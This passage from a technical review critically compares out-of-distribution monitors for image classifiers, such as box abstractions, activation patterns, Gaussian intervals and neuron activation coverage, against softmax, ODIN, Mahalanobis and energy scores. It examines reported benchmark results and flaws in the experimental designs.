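The first experiment used MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and GTSRB traffic signs. For increasing values of $k$, starting at 2, Henzinger and colleagues trained a network on the first $k$ classes of a dataset, built the monitor from the same training images, and ran both on the test images of all classes. About 80% of the MNIST test images are novel when two digits are known, and about 10% when nine are. Changing the order of the classes made no significant difference in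 further runs.

The networks are small, with two convolutional layers followed by two to four hidden layers of ordinary neurons. They correctly classify 99% of MNIST test images from known classes, compared with the 71% to 95% mentioned earlier for CIFAR-10.

Softmax confidence ran at two thresholds, 0.9 and 0.99. With $k$ classes the largest probability can't fall below $1/k$, so the authors rescaled each threshold to the range that remains:

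$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{k} + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right).$$

For $\alpha = 0.9$ this gives 0.95 with two known classes and 0.911 with nine. The rescaling helps softmax confidence catch more novel inputs when few classes are known, but softmax confidence still did badly in those cases.

A plot of the softmax outputs suggests why. The network was trained to recognize three kinds of clothing, and the plot shows its outputs for 1,000 test images of each, plus 1,000 of a fourth kind. Each output consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it can be plotted as a point on a triangle. Most of the points, including most of those for novel images, were at the corners or along the edges, where at least one class has a probability of zero. A threshold must therefore be very close to 1 to reject many novel images.

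The third competing method was the activation-pattern monitor, applied to the last hidden layer. It was tested only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST because it ran out of memory on the larger layer of the other network.

Henzinger and colleagues published their results as stacked bar charts, without a table of rates, although their code stores the intermediate results in data files. They describe the boxes' detection performance as remarkable. On MNIST, boxes on the last hidden layer alone were precise enough when the network had been trained on many of the digits. When it had been trained on few, boxes on the last three hidden layers together detected more novel inputs than boxes on any single layer.

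Differences between the bars for neighbouring values of $k$ may come from the training run. For traffic signs, the network with 19 known classes made more wrong predictions than the one with 18, and the authors confirmed on the test set that it was a worse network.

Building the boxes for MNIST reportedly took 8 seconds, against 48 seconds for the activation-pattern monitor. The 8 seconds exclude clustering, which took another 159 seconds on average, though the boxes covered four layers and the patterns only one. The boxes have a clearer advantage at run time, taking 2 seconds for 10,000 images against 17 for the patterns. Softmax confidence requires no separate monitor to be built or run, since the network computes the probabilities anyway.

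A side experiment comparing boxes with octagons has a similar problem, because the boxes monitored four layers and the octagons only one. The boxes detected more novel inputs with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121, but this doesn't show that a box is the better shape for a given layer.

### Problems with the first test

The main measure mixes detecting novel images with detecting misclassified familiar ones, because Henzinger and colleagues count every rejected wrong prediction as a true positive. This hardly matters on MNIST. If a network is trained on nine digits and classifies them with 99% accuracy, the test set has about 90 misclassified familiar images and 1,000 novel ones.

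Misclassified familiar images affect the CIFAR-10 results a great deal. Accuracy usually falls as a network has to tell more classes apart, so suppose the 71% belongs to the network with nine classes. The test set then has 9,000 familiar images, of which 2,610 are misclassified, and only 1,000 novel ones. A monitor that caught every familiar mistake but no novel images would get a true-positive bar of 26%, while a perfect novelty detector that accepted all familiar images would get 10%. At $k = 2$ with 95% accuracy, there are only 100 familiar mistakes and 8,000 novel images. So as the number of known classes grows, the CIFAR-10 bars go from measuring novelty detection to measuring mostly error detection. It's not obvious which detector this favours, but the bars don't show which one is better at detecting unknown classes.

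The last bar in each group shows the results for boxes enlarged to also enclose the test images of the known classes, which guarantees no false alarms on those images. The detection rate often barely fell, so many novel inputs evidently lie far enough outside the original boxes that the enlarged ones still exclude them.

The bar poorly predicts false alarms in use, though. Adding the test images increases an MNIST class from about 6,000 images to about 7,000. For 40 independent neurons and one box per class, the formula gives an expected false-alarm rate on fresh images of 1.3% before the addition and 1.1% after it, not zero.

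Another weakness is that the false-alarm rates differ between detectors. Softmax confidence was tested at two thresholds and the box monitor at one size, and these settings were not adjusted to give the same rate. For MNIST with five known digits, the authors plotted the results for a range of box sizes and found that enlarging every box by 9% removed all false alarms. They could have used this plot to pick the size at which the boxes raised as many false alarms as softmax confidence did, and compared detection at that size.

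The boxes also received more tuning than softmax. They were given coarser clusters and enlarged for traffic signs, while the nominal softmax thresholds stayed at 0.9 and 0.99 for all four datasets. The tuning had a practical reason, but a user with a new dataset would have to find the right values without knowing which inputs are novel.

Softmax confidence was also the weakest statistical baseline Henzinger and colleagues could have chosen. They describe ODIN in their related work but did not run it or the Mahalanobis score, and the energy score did not exist yet.

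Their unsuccessful attempt to combine boxes with softmax confidence has the same gap as the main comparison. One version checked the boxes first and applied the softmax threshold to whatever they accepted. This combination rejects everything that either detector rejects, so it raises the false-alarm rate along with the detection rate. The authors don't report a test in which both detectors are loosened until the combination raises no more false alarms than the boxes alone, which would be needed to find out whether it helps.

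### A graded distance that learns from its mistakes

The follow-up, *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2021), replaces the yes-or-no membership test with a distance. This distance is nearly the enlargement factor from the previous section, but it is measured from the centre of each cluster, which need not be the middle of the box. For example, if four training values are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the cluster centre is 0.25 and half the width of the box is 0.5. The training value 1 is 0.75 from the centre, and dividing by the half-width gives a distance of 1.5. The monitor would therefore reject it at a threshold of 1, although the original box accepts it. *Into the Unknown* also usually applies principal component analysis (PCA) beforehand to re-express the neuron values along their main directions of variation.

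The purpose of the graded distance is to let the monitor adapt while it runs. The experiment works as follows.

1. The network starts out knowing about half of the classes and receives a stream of images from all of them.
2. Whenever the monitor warns, it asks a human for the correct label.
3. Once enough labelled images of a new class have come in, the system retrains the network to recognise that class and rebuilds the monitor.
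4. If the share of correct warnings drops below 90%, the monitor moves its cluster centres and raises the threshold of any class whose images it wrongly rejected.

The threshold for each class starts at 1. After a false alarm at distance $d$, the new threshold is

$$t + (d - t)\,\frac{s^*}{s},$$

where $t$ is the old threshold, $s$ the number of images of that class collected so far and $s^*$ the number needed to learn a new class. If $s^*/s$ is 0.05, a false alarm at distance 1.4 moves a threshold of 1 to 1.02. The division by $s$ keeps a single outlier from opening the monitor too far.

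Lukina and colleagues compared this monitor with plain boxes, with softmax confidence at a threshold of 0.9, and with random warnings on 5% of inputs. Every strategy had the same limit on questions to the human. For a fifth dataset, EMNIST, which has 47 classes of handwritten characters, they raised both the rate of random warnings and the limit on questions to 10%. The table gives each strategy's *precision*, the share of its warnings that were correct, averaged over five runs. The number in brackets is the highest number of classes the network had learned. The CIFAR-10 figure for random warnings comes from *Into the unknown*, the extended version by Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues (2023).

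| Dataset | Graded distance | Plain boxes | Softmax confidence | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 81% (10) | 60% (10) | 71% (10) | 48% (6) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 74% (9) | 54% (9) | 70% (10) | 50% (8) |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% (10) | 61% (10) | 53% (10) | 41% (10) |
| GTSRB | 67% (37) | 70% (38) | 75% (34) | 29% (25) |
| EMNIST | 81% (42) | 71% (47) | 69% (47) | 39% (47) |

The graded distance has the highest precision on every dataset except the traffic signs (GTSRB), but softmax confidence beats plain boxes by 5 to 16 points on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and GTSRB. Plain boxes do better than softmax confidence by 8 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2 on EMNIST, where the spread over the five runs is 1 to 2 points.

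Precision ignores the novel inputs that a monitor misses. If half of the inputs are novel, a monitor that rejects 30% of novel inputs and 5% of familiar ones has a precision of 86%. A monitor that rejects 80% of novel inputs and 20% of familiar ones catches far more, but its precision is 80%. Lukina and colleagues say they prefer few false alarms, which is reasonable when every warning takes some of a human's time. But their monitor also made the fewest queries to the human on four of the five datasets, so part of its advantage may come from warning less often.

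The strategies' tasks also diverged during the tests, because once a network learns a new class, images of that class are no longer novel and correct warnings become harder to make. On EMNIST, the graded monitor's network learned at most 42 classes, whereas every other strategy, including random warnings, reached all 47. The graded monitor's higher precision there may partly reflect the novel images that were still arriving. MNIST and CIFAR-10 allow a fairer comparison, because the graded monitor, plain boxes and softmax confidence all reached ten classes. The graded monitor did best on both datasets, while plain boxes and softmax confidence each beat the other on one.

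Even on CIFAR-10, a correct warning often had nothing to do with novelty, because Kueffner and colleagues count warnings about misclassified images of known classes as true positives. By the end, the adapted network classified only 54% of test images correctly, so it would have been wrong on 46% even if no unknown class remained.

The graded monitor's gain over plain boxes probably has little to do with grading itself. While its threshold stays at 1, it accepts roughly the same inputs as the boxes. It does better because it uses the human's answers to loosen the threshold for classes that cause false alarms, and Lukina and colleagues confirm on MNIST that the moving threshold and PCA both raised precision. They could have used the same answers to lower the softmax threshold, for instance for newly learned classes, on which they suspect the network is less confident, but they let only their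 own monitor adapt. The experiment therefore supports learning from feedback, but it does not show that adapting a threshold on the distance between neuron values works better than adapting one on softmax probability.

Kueffner and colleagues attribute the traffic-sign result to the similarity of the signs. Once the network has learned most of them, a new sign shares so many features with the known ones that its distance is small. This would be a problem for any detector that relies on those features, and a driving system would meet new inputs that resemble known ones in this way.

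They also retrain the network to suit the monitor, adding the graded distance of each training image to the usual loss so that the network packs the images of a class closer together. To protect the original task, they reduce the weight on this distance to zero as accuracy falls towards a limit set by the user. They report much better monitoring at equal accuracy. However, the method loses one advantage of the original box monitor, which works with a finished network. Retraining might also change the network's softmax confidence.

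### Means and spreads in place of extremes

In 2021 Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, proposed a monitor that is closer to statistics. For every class $c$ and every watched neuron $i$, it stores the mean $\mu_{c,i}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{c,i}$ of the training values. A neuron votes for an input if its value lies in

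$$[\mu_{c,i} - 2\sigma_{c,i},\; \mu_{c,i} + 2\sigma_{c,i}]$$

for the predicted class $c$. The monitor rejects the input if too few neurons vote for it.

Voting is essential with intervals this narrow. A Gaussian value is outside two standard deviations 4.6% of the time, so with 40 independent neurons, about 84% of familiar inputs would have at least one neuron out of range, and the average would be 1.8 neurons per input. A box monitor instead uses wide intervals and flags an input if any neuron is outside its interval. One extreme training image can stretch a box much more than it shifts a mean and a standard deviation.

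To check the Gaussian assumption, Hashemi and colleagues plotted the values of one random neuron from each of three layers on four datasets. They consider the fit very accurate for four of the twelve neurons and note small deviations for five others. They conclude that the values look more Gaussian than uniform, which is a weak claim. The monitor does not depend heavily on the assumption, since the voting threshold can compensate if more or fewer values than expected fall inside the intervals.

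The test copies the design of Henzinger and colleagues, with the same datasets, network architectures and growing number of known classes, and both monitors cover all the fully connected hidden layers. Its one clear improvement is to set the Gaussian monitor's voting threshold in each run so that its false alarms roughly match those of the box monitor before comparing detection. The Gaussian monitor's detection was mostly comparable or better, and clearly better on CIFAR-10.

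Their definition of false alarms complicates this. Type-1 error normally means the share of familiar inputs that a monitor rejects, but they define it as the share of rejected inputs that are familiar. That share also depends on the mix of familiar and novel inputs in the test set. By their definition, a monitor that rejects 60% of novel inputs and 5% of familiar ones would have a Type-1 error of 2% if two of ten classes were known, and 43% if nine were. This may be one reason why the values in their charts are as high as about 60% on MNIST and 90% on CIFAR-10.

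Matching monitors on this share still allows a usable comparison. Loosening a monitor normally makes its remaining warnings more reliable, so if two monitors' warnings are equally reliable, the one that catches more would normally also catch more at equal false-alarm rates. However, the match was only approximate.

Across both monitors and all numbers of known classes, the charts show detection rates of roughly 65% to 95% on MNIST, 30% to 90% on Fashion-MNIST, 10% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and 86% to 98% on traffic signs. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that both monitors sometimes detect too few novel inputs or raise too many false alarms for industrial use.

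They also measured how the choice of layer affects their monitor on MNIST. The network has eight layers, and of those they monitored, layer 8 is the closest to the output.

| Watched layers | False alarms, as they define them | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.7% | 44.6% |
| 6 | 5.3% | 69.2% |
| 7 | 5.4% | 73.0% |
| 8 | 6.4% | 73.5% |
| 6 and 7 | 6.5% | 77.0% |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 7.5% | 79.5% |
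| 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 9.8% | 80.0% |

Layer 5 is the weakest on its own, and adding it to the other three raises detection by half a point while false alarms rise from 7.5% to 9.8%. When only one layer is monitored, the choice of layer changes the result by up to 29 points. Comparisons that fix the layer in advance may therefore reflect that choice as much as the monitor.

Hashemi and colleagues conclude that handling outliers by voting matters more than capturing correlations between neurons with boxes. Their experiment doesn't isolate these effects, because their monitor differs from the box monitors in its intervals, voting rule, lack of clustering and adjustable threshold all at once. Box monitors also capture only some correlations, and only by clustering into several boxes. Testing boxes with a vote, or Gaussian intervals without one, would have shown which change mattered.

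They discuss ODIN and the Mahalanobis score as closely related to their method but tested neither. As a next step, they suggest fitting a joint Gaussian to a whole layer and setting a threshold on the distance from it, which is essentially the Mahalanobis score without the shared covariance. The later paper *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) instead combines the Gaussian monitor with boxes.

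### Boxes for right and wrong predictions

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, keep the boxes but add a second set for each class, built from training images that the network wrongly assigned to it. The monitor accepts an input that is only in the boxes for correct predictions, labels an input in both sets "uncertain", and rejects everything else. On MNIST, few images are available to build the second set, because the network is 99.76% accurate on the 60,000 training images and so makes only 144 mistakes, or about 14 per class.

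The "resolution" measures how much empty space clustering removes. Wu and colleagues divide the box around a whole class into equal cells and count those that the clusters' boxes touch. In their example, a box around five points has 25 cells and the boxes of its two clusters touch seven, so they cover 28%. A user can try several values of the clustering threshold $\tau$ and see where the coverage changes.

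Their experiment compares box monitors only with each other, not with any statistical detector. It uses 10,000 digits as familiar inputs and 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images as novel ones. Boxes on the output layer raised very few false alarms but missed a great many clothing images unless $\tau$ was small. That is a weak result for novel inputs so different from the familiar ones. Softmax confidence would have been an easy comparison to add, because it is computed from the same layer and needs no fitting.

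Wu and colleagues report that choosing $\tau$ separately for each class always gives a higher F1 score, a combination of precision and detection rate, than using one $\tau$ for all classes. When the user picks $\tau$ on the test results, the best separate choice can never be worse, because it could use the same $\tau$ for every class. Their more useful finding is that the best layer to monitor differs between networks. The output layer worked best for the digit network, but the fourth layer from the end usually worked best for a network trained on clothing. They know of no rule that predicts the best layer, so a user without novel images has to guess.

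### What proposers' own tests can show

A method's authors can credibly show that it runs, how much computation it needs and where it fails. Their own tests are enough to establish that checking a box takes a fraction of a millisecond, or that many novel images fall outside the boxes. Their rankings are less trustworthy, because they spend their effort on their own method and choose the settings of its rivals. Even in good faith, they notice when their own method needs coarser clusters but may miss that a rival needs a different threshold.

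The same three authors have tested plain boxes both as their new proposal and, later, as a baseline. Boxes looked stronger than softmax confidence when they were the proposal, but had lower precision than softmax confidence on three of five datasets when they were a baseline. The measure and some of the networks also changed, so the reversal can't be attributed to the change of role alone. The second result still deserves more weight in comparing the two methods, because by then the authors were promoting neither.

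Softmax confidence is the only statistical detector from the machine-learning literature in any of these experiments, so they don't show how box monitors would compare with ODIN, the Mahalanobis score or energy-based detectors.

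## Activation-pattern monitors against confidence and distance scores

Activation-pattern monitors record which neurons were on together, whereas box monitors check each neuron separately. Researchers have tested pattern-based detectors against more of the statistical methods, including ODIN, the Mahalanobis score and energy. But those tests came years after the original paper and used substantially different designs.

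### Warnings on familiar digits and stop signs

Cheng and colleagues trained one network on MNIST digits and another on GTSRB traffic signs. The digit monitor covered all 40 neurons of the last hidden layer, and the stop-sign monitor covered 21 of 84. For each Hamming allowance $\gamma$, they measured how often the monitor warned on validation images and how often the network had misclassified the images that triggered warnings. They published percentages, which match the following counts if the digit monitor checked 10,000 images and the stop-sign monitor checked 240.

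| Monitor | $\gamma$ | Warnings | Real errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 766 (7.7%) | 82 (10.7%) |
| Digits | 1 | 201 (2.0%) | 44 (21.9%) |
| Digits | 2 | 60 (0.6%) | 19 (31.7%) |
| Stop sign | 0 | 79 (32.9%) | 8 (10.1%) |
| Stop sign | 1 | 36 (15.0%) | 7 (19.4%) |
| Stop sign | 2 | 17 (7.1%) | 7 (41.2%) |
| Stop sign | 3 | 11 (4.6%) | 6 (54.5%) |

The digit network misclassified 119 of the 10,000 images, so about 1.2% of randomly flagged images would be errors. At $\gamma = 2$, nearly a third of the images the monitor flagged were errors, but it flagged only 19 of the 119. At $\gamma = 0$, it flagged 82 of the errors and also 684 correctly classified digits.

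Loosening the stop-sign monitor worked better. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 3 removed 68 warnings, only two of which were about real errors. Six of the remaining 11 warnings were about real errors, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for this share runs from 23% to 83%. A $\gamma$ tuned to these images may also do somewhat worse on new ones.

All of these images belong to familiar classes, so the experiment measures how well the monitor detects errors, not how well it detects novel inputs. Cheng and colleagues also didn't compare the monitor with any other detector. They could easily have tested softmax confidence by rejecting the 60 least confident digits and checking whether more or fewer than 19 were errors. Without such a test, the results show that unfamiliar patterns often accompany errors, but not that patterns are more informative than the probability the network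 already outputs.

Cheng and colleagues argue that their monitor would be easier to certify than a statistical detector, because any pattern it reports as unseen is certain to be absent from the stored set. But an unseen pattern doesn't necessarily mean that the network has misclassified the input. At $\gamma = 0$, 71 of the 79 stop-sign warnings were for images the network had classified correctly.

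### Patterns from convolutional layers

Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022) extended the method to larger networks in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*. Most layers in these networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of channels, each a grid of values that shows where in the image a learned feature occurs. A layer with 512 channels of 28 by 28 values has 401,408 neurons, too many for a practical pattern. Olber and colleagues shorten the pattern in two steps and then compare patterns much as before.

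1. Reduce each channel to one number, either its maximum or its average.
2. Set the channel's bit to 1 if this number is above a threshold, the $p$-th percentile, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Store the resulting pattern for every training image.
4. Score a new input by the Hamming distance from its pattern to the nearest stored one.

The original threshold of zero would be little use here, because the maximum of 784 values is likely to be positive for almost any image. The definition of the percentile is ambiguous. The text describes a percentile across the channels of one image, while the formula computes a separate percentile for each channel across a dataset. With 512 channels and $p = 90$, the first version sets about 51 channels to one for every image, and the second sets each channel to one for about a tenth of the images.

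To justify using bits, Olber and colleagues prove that a ReLU neuron gets no weight update from a training example for which it is off. This doesn't show that the values of active neurons are irrelevant. The proof also concerns a neuron's true on/off state, whereas the bits from a convolutional layer record whether a pooled value exceeded a percentile.

Storing patterns as a plain list avoids the memory problem that Henzinger and colleagues had with decision diagrams. For 50,000 training images and 512 channels, the list takes 3.2 MB per layer. The detector took 8 milliseconds per image with VGG-16 (an older convolutional network) and 15 with ResNet-50. On the same two networks, energy took 3 and 8 milliseconds, ODIN 10 and 28, and the Mahalanobis score 217 and 86.

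The detector also combines several layers. For each layer, a search finds the percentile and pooling type that best separate familiar images from a validation set of novel ones. The detector then uses the $k$ layers with the highest validation accuracy. They either vote, or contribute to a score

$$\sum_{l} (d_l - \tau_l),$$

where $d_l$ is the scaled Hamming distance in layer $l$ and $\tau_l$ is that layer's scaled threshold. The search also sets the thresholds with the help of novel images. The original activation-pattern monitor needed no novel images at all, so its results and those of the new detector are not interchangeable.

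Olber and colleagues call their detector NAP, for neuron activation patterns. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same initials for an unrelated score. That score relies on the observation that familiar images are more likely to produce a few very strong responses within a channel, and it does not compare an input with stored patterns.

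### Results on seven datasets

Each run of the comparison used a familiar dataset, a novel one for tuning, and a different novel one for testing. Using different novel datasets for tuning and testing makes the comparison harder and more realistic than ODIN's original test. Olber and colleagues drew the datasets from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, NotMNIST (letters in various typefaces), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (photographs in ten classes) and Tiny ImageNet. They ran 308 experiments per method and averaged the results.

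The table gives AUROC in percent, with VGG-16 before the slash and ResNet-50 after it. For the pattern detector, it shows the summed-score version with the highest AUROC on each network.

| Familiar data | Patterns | Mahalanobis | ODIN | Energy | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 99.6 | 98.1 / 92.5 | 98.8 / 97.6 | 93.7 / 91.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 98.4 / 98.7 | 98.6 / 98.1 | 88.8 / 83.4 | 95.1 / 90.7 | 74.1 / 83.4 |
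| CIFAR-10 | 83.6 / 83.6 | 88.7 / 84.9 | 91.5 / 92.3 | 86.3 / 89.4 | 82.5 / 84.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2 / 66.1 | 68.2 / 65.4 | 78.4 / 76.0 | 74.5 / 65.6 | 70.2 / 58.3 |
| STL-10 | 95.2 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 75.8 | 89.1 / 88.9 | 86.6 / 82.4 | 69.4 / 75.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.9 / 83.3 | 84.3 / 81.8 | 74.9 / 83.2 | 50.0 / 70.9 | 67.0 / 65.4 |
| All | 91.4 / 85.7 | 88.4 / 84.6 | 86.5 / 85.6 | 81.5 / 82.5 | 76.2 / 76.2 |

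Olber and colleagues say that activation patterns beat the other methods "by a considerable margin". The patterns' average is 3.0 points above that of the Mahalanobis score on VGG-16, but only 0.06 points above ODIN's on ResNet-50.

Pattern detectors also have a clear weakness on CIFAR-10 that the averages don't show. ODIN beats them there by about 8 points on one network and 9 on the other, and energy beats them on both. Even softmax confidence does better on CIFAR-10 when the detectors are compared instead by accuracy at a threshold set on the tuning images. It reaches 77.1% and 78.1% on the two networks, compared with 74.4% and 76.1% for the best pattern detector. Patterns do best relative to these other methods on VGG-16 with STL-10 or Tiny ImageNet as the familiar data.

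The energy score's 50.0% on Tiny ImageNet with VGG-16 is suspicious because it is no better than chance, while ODIN and softmax confidence get 74.9% and 67.0% from the same network's outputs. Olber and colleagues do not explain it. Without Tiny ImageNet, the average lead of patterns over energy on VGG-16 shrinks from about 10 points to about 3.

These figures don't separate near from far novelty, since each averages over all the novel datasets in its row. It's also unclear exactly which runs they include. Seven datasets allow only 210 ordered triples, so the total of 308 experiments must come from either counting the networks separately or including further novel images, such as the random noise used in the supplement.

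### The role of tuning

Olber and colleagues tried 16 configurations on each network, varying the number of layers, the selection rule and the method of combining layers. For each network, they included two of these in the main comparison, one of which was the most accurate of the 16. The accuracies in the two tables are identical, so they evidently used the test results to choose the configurations.

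This matters because the accuracy margins are small. On VGG-16 only two of the 16 configurations beat the Mahalanobis score's 82.3%, and on ResNet-50 seven of 16 beat its 78.9%. A user who picked a configuration in advance could easily have chosen one less accurate than the Mahalanobis score. The lead in AUROC looks more reliable. According to Olber and colleagues, one fixed configuration with five layers has the best AUROC on both networks, though its accuracy on VGG-16 is at most 81.1%.

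*Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (2023) ran the competing detectors with the parameters from the official implementations, but tuned the layers, percentiles and pooling types of its own method for each task. Some of that tuning is unavoidable, because no setting works everywhere. The paper's supplementary material gives results for the fifth layer of a VGG-16 network trained on Fashion-MNIST. With a percentile of 30, accuracy was 83% when the novel images were MNIST digits and 67% when they were random noise. With a percentile of 90, it was 64% for digits and 79% for noise.

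For most pairs of datasets, some combination of layer and settings separates familiar from novel images very accurately, but a user needs suitable novel images to find it. Olber and colleagues report that accuracy on the tuning images correlates with accuracy on the test images, which is some evidence that their search finds settings that transfer.

### From stored patterns to coverage

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind the energy score, depart further from the original monitor in *Neuron Activation Coverage* (NAC). They object that reducing a neuron to on or off discards useful information about its distribution. They borrow the software-testing principle that rarely tested code is more likely to contain bugs, and apply it to ranges of neuron values that are rare in training.

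NAC first combines each neuron's value $z_i$ with its influence on the output. Let $p$ be the network's softmax probabilities and $u$ the uniform distribution over the classes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(u \,\|\, p)$ measures how far apart they are, and is zero when the network has no preference for any class. The *state* of neuron $i$ is

$$\hat{z}_i = \sigma\!\left(\alpha \, z_i \, \frac{\partial D(u \,\|\, p)}{\partial z_i}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

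where $\alpha$ controls how steeply the state responds. A neuron with no influence on the divergence has a state of 0.5. The gradient requires a backward pass through part of the network for every input.

The detector then works as follows.

1. Compute the states for a sample of training images and sort each neuron's states into $M$ intervals.
2. For a new input, find the interval that contains each neuron's state and count the training images in it, $O_i$.
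3. Turn the count into a coverage of $\min(O_i / O^*, 1)$, where $O^*$ is the number of images needed for full coverage.
4. Average the coverage over the neurons in a layer, add up the averages from several layers, and reject the input if the total is below a threshold.

For example, suppose $O^* = 50$ and the states of three neurons fall into intervals with 80, 20 and 0 training images. Their coverages are 1, 0.4 and 0, so the layer's average is 0.47.

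NAC and activation-pattern monitors both rely on the assumption that neuron states rarely seen in training indicate novelty. However, NAC does not record which neurons were on together, keep a separate record for each class, or define an enclosing set. A stricter version with $O^* = 1$ that accepted an input only if every neuron had full coverage would be an abstraction monitor, similar to a box with gaps, and would accept every image used to build it. Averaging removes this guarantee, because a training image with many rare states can have a score below the threshold.

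Averaging makes the detector much less sensitive to individual neurons. In NAC, one unusual neuron among 512 changes the layer's average by at most 0.2 percentage points. Liu, Tian and colleagues build their NAC detector for CIFAR from only 1,000 training images, 2% of the total. A single plain box built from that many images around 512 independent neurons would reject about 64% of familiar inputs.

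The influence term, which adds information about the network's output, accounts for much of NAC's performance. In a test on ImageNet with the last block of ResNet-50, NAC had an AUROC of 94.6% with the full state and 89.4% with the neuron's value alone. The energy score averaged 89.5% on this network, so the part of NAC closest to an abstraction monitor matches energy here, and NAC's lead comes from the influence term.

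### Margins over energy and Mahalanobis

Liu, Tian and colleagues claim to beat 21 earlier methods on three benchmarks. They use OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, and their main comparison tests far novelty. AUROC is a safer measure here than FPR95, because the two groups define FPR95 in opposite ways and it is unclear which version the software computed.

The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the novel datasets. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, a newer type of network without ResNet's convolutional blocks.

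| Familiar data and network | NAC | Energy | Mahalanobis | Softmax | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.6 | 91.2 | 89.7 | 90.7 | 93.5 (ViM) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 87.0 | 79.8 | 69.4 | 77.8 | 82.9 (RMDS) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 95.3 | 89.5 | 74.2 | 85.2 | 95.7 (ASH) |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 93.2 | 79.0 | 92.6 | 86.0 | 92.8 (ViM) |

ViM combines features with raw outputs, RMDS is a variant of the Mahalanobis score, and ASH modifies neuron values before scoring the input. ASH beats NAC on ResNet-50 but drops to about 52% on ViT-B/16, so NAC's claim to lead on ImageNet depends on averaging the results from the two networks.

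NAC leads energy by 3 to 14 points. Its lead over the Mahalanobis score varies more, from 21 points on ResNet-50 to 0.6 on ViT-B/16, where the Mahalanobis score does better on two of the three novel datasets. A reported lead over the Mahalanobis score therefore means little unless the network is specified.

The version of the Mahalanobis score also matters. Liu, Tian and colleagues list one that combines several layers, and its AUROC on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the novel data is only 66.6%, compared with 91.2% for the plain version. Lee and colleagues had found that combining layers and shifting the input helped a great deal on the same pair of datasets, but they used a different network.

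The results for CIFAR-100 depend heavily on the novel dataset. NAC beats energy by 14 points on MNIST digits, 10 on SVHN house numbers and 11 on textures, but loses by 6 on Places365, a set of scene photographs (73.1% against 79.5%). Liu, Tian and colleagues suggest that the network's modest accuracy on CIFAR-100, 77%, makes its neurons unstable. That explanation is incomplete, because the same network did very well on the other three datasets.

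With only the last block of the CIFAR-100 network, NAC's AUROC is 58.4%, not far above chance. Adding the block before it raises this to 85.3%. Liu, Tian and colleagues note that earlier layers tend to reflect an image's style, while later ones reflect its content. NAC may therefore be detecting the unusual look of digits and textures, which would help less with photographs of scenes. The low result for the last block suggests that other monitors that watch only layers close to the output, as the original box and pattern monitors do, may also perform poorly.

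Liu, Tian and colleagues report near-novelty results only with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. NAC averages 90.9% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, against 87.6% for energy, 84.2% for Mahalanobis and 88.0% for softmax confidence. The best competing method, which scores an input by its distance to the nearest training examples, averages 90.6%. NAC's lead over it on CIFAR-100 is 0.05 points, far less than the variation between training runs. The lead is larger on Tiny ImageNet, but the novel images used for tuning also came from that dataset.

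Tuning gives NAC an advantage over energy and softmax confidence, which have almost nothing to tune. NAC has three settings for each of four layers, and Liu, Tian and colleagues chose them using both familiar and novel validation images. Performance is especially sensitive to the steepness $\alpha$. With the last block of the CIFAR-10 network, AUROC falls from 93.2% at $\alpha = 100$ to 86.0% at 500 and 54.7% at 1,000. The chosen values of $\alpha$ range from 0.001 to 3,000 across layers and networks, so copying them to a new network would be risky.

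*Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) adapts NAC to regression, where a network predicts a number instead of a class. On six of ten small datasets, the adapted score correlated with novelty better than both an ensemble of networks and MC dropout, which estimates uncertainty by repeating a prediction with random neurons switched off. The novel inputs were artificial values centred four standard deviations from the training mean, and the tuning used inputs of the same kind. The result suggests that NAC can work outside image classification, but the experiment did not test its margins over energy and Mahalanobis detectors.

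## Independent tests on traffic signs and CIFAR-10

In 2021, Ferreira and colleagues, who work on the safety of autonomous systems in Toulouse, compared a box monitor with ODIN. They had proposed neither method. Several of them later ran larger comparisons that counted how many of the network's mistakes each monitor caught, as well as how many novel inputs.

### Three monitors on 79 test sets

Ferreira and colleagues built 79 test sets from their five kinds of threat: new classes, noise, anomalies, distributional shifts such as fog and snow, and adversarial inputs. The classifier was LeNet, a convolutional network from the 1990s, tiny by current standards. They tested boxes, ODIN and a monitor that reconstructs each image and rejects those it reconstructs badly, on the assumption that it has learned to reconstruct only familiar images.

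In the three tests with unknown classes, the box monitor had Matthews correlations (MCC) of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.15, and ODIN had 0.03, 0.23 and 0.07. The box monitor scored higher in two of the tests and on average, 0.16 against 0.11. But ODIN scored 0.12 higher in the other test, so three tests are too few to rank them. Ferreira and colleagues found no significant difference between the monitors.

On fog and snow images, the box monitor's false-alarm rate was close to 100%. A monitor that rejects nearly everything also catches nearly every novel image, so a high detection rate in those tests would not show that the monitor can tell novel images from familiar ones.

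The box monitor also lowered the network's score on familiar traffic signs, from 0.96 to 0.64. If the score is accuracy and a rejected image counts as a failure, the monitor rejected a third of the signs that the network had classified correctly.
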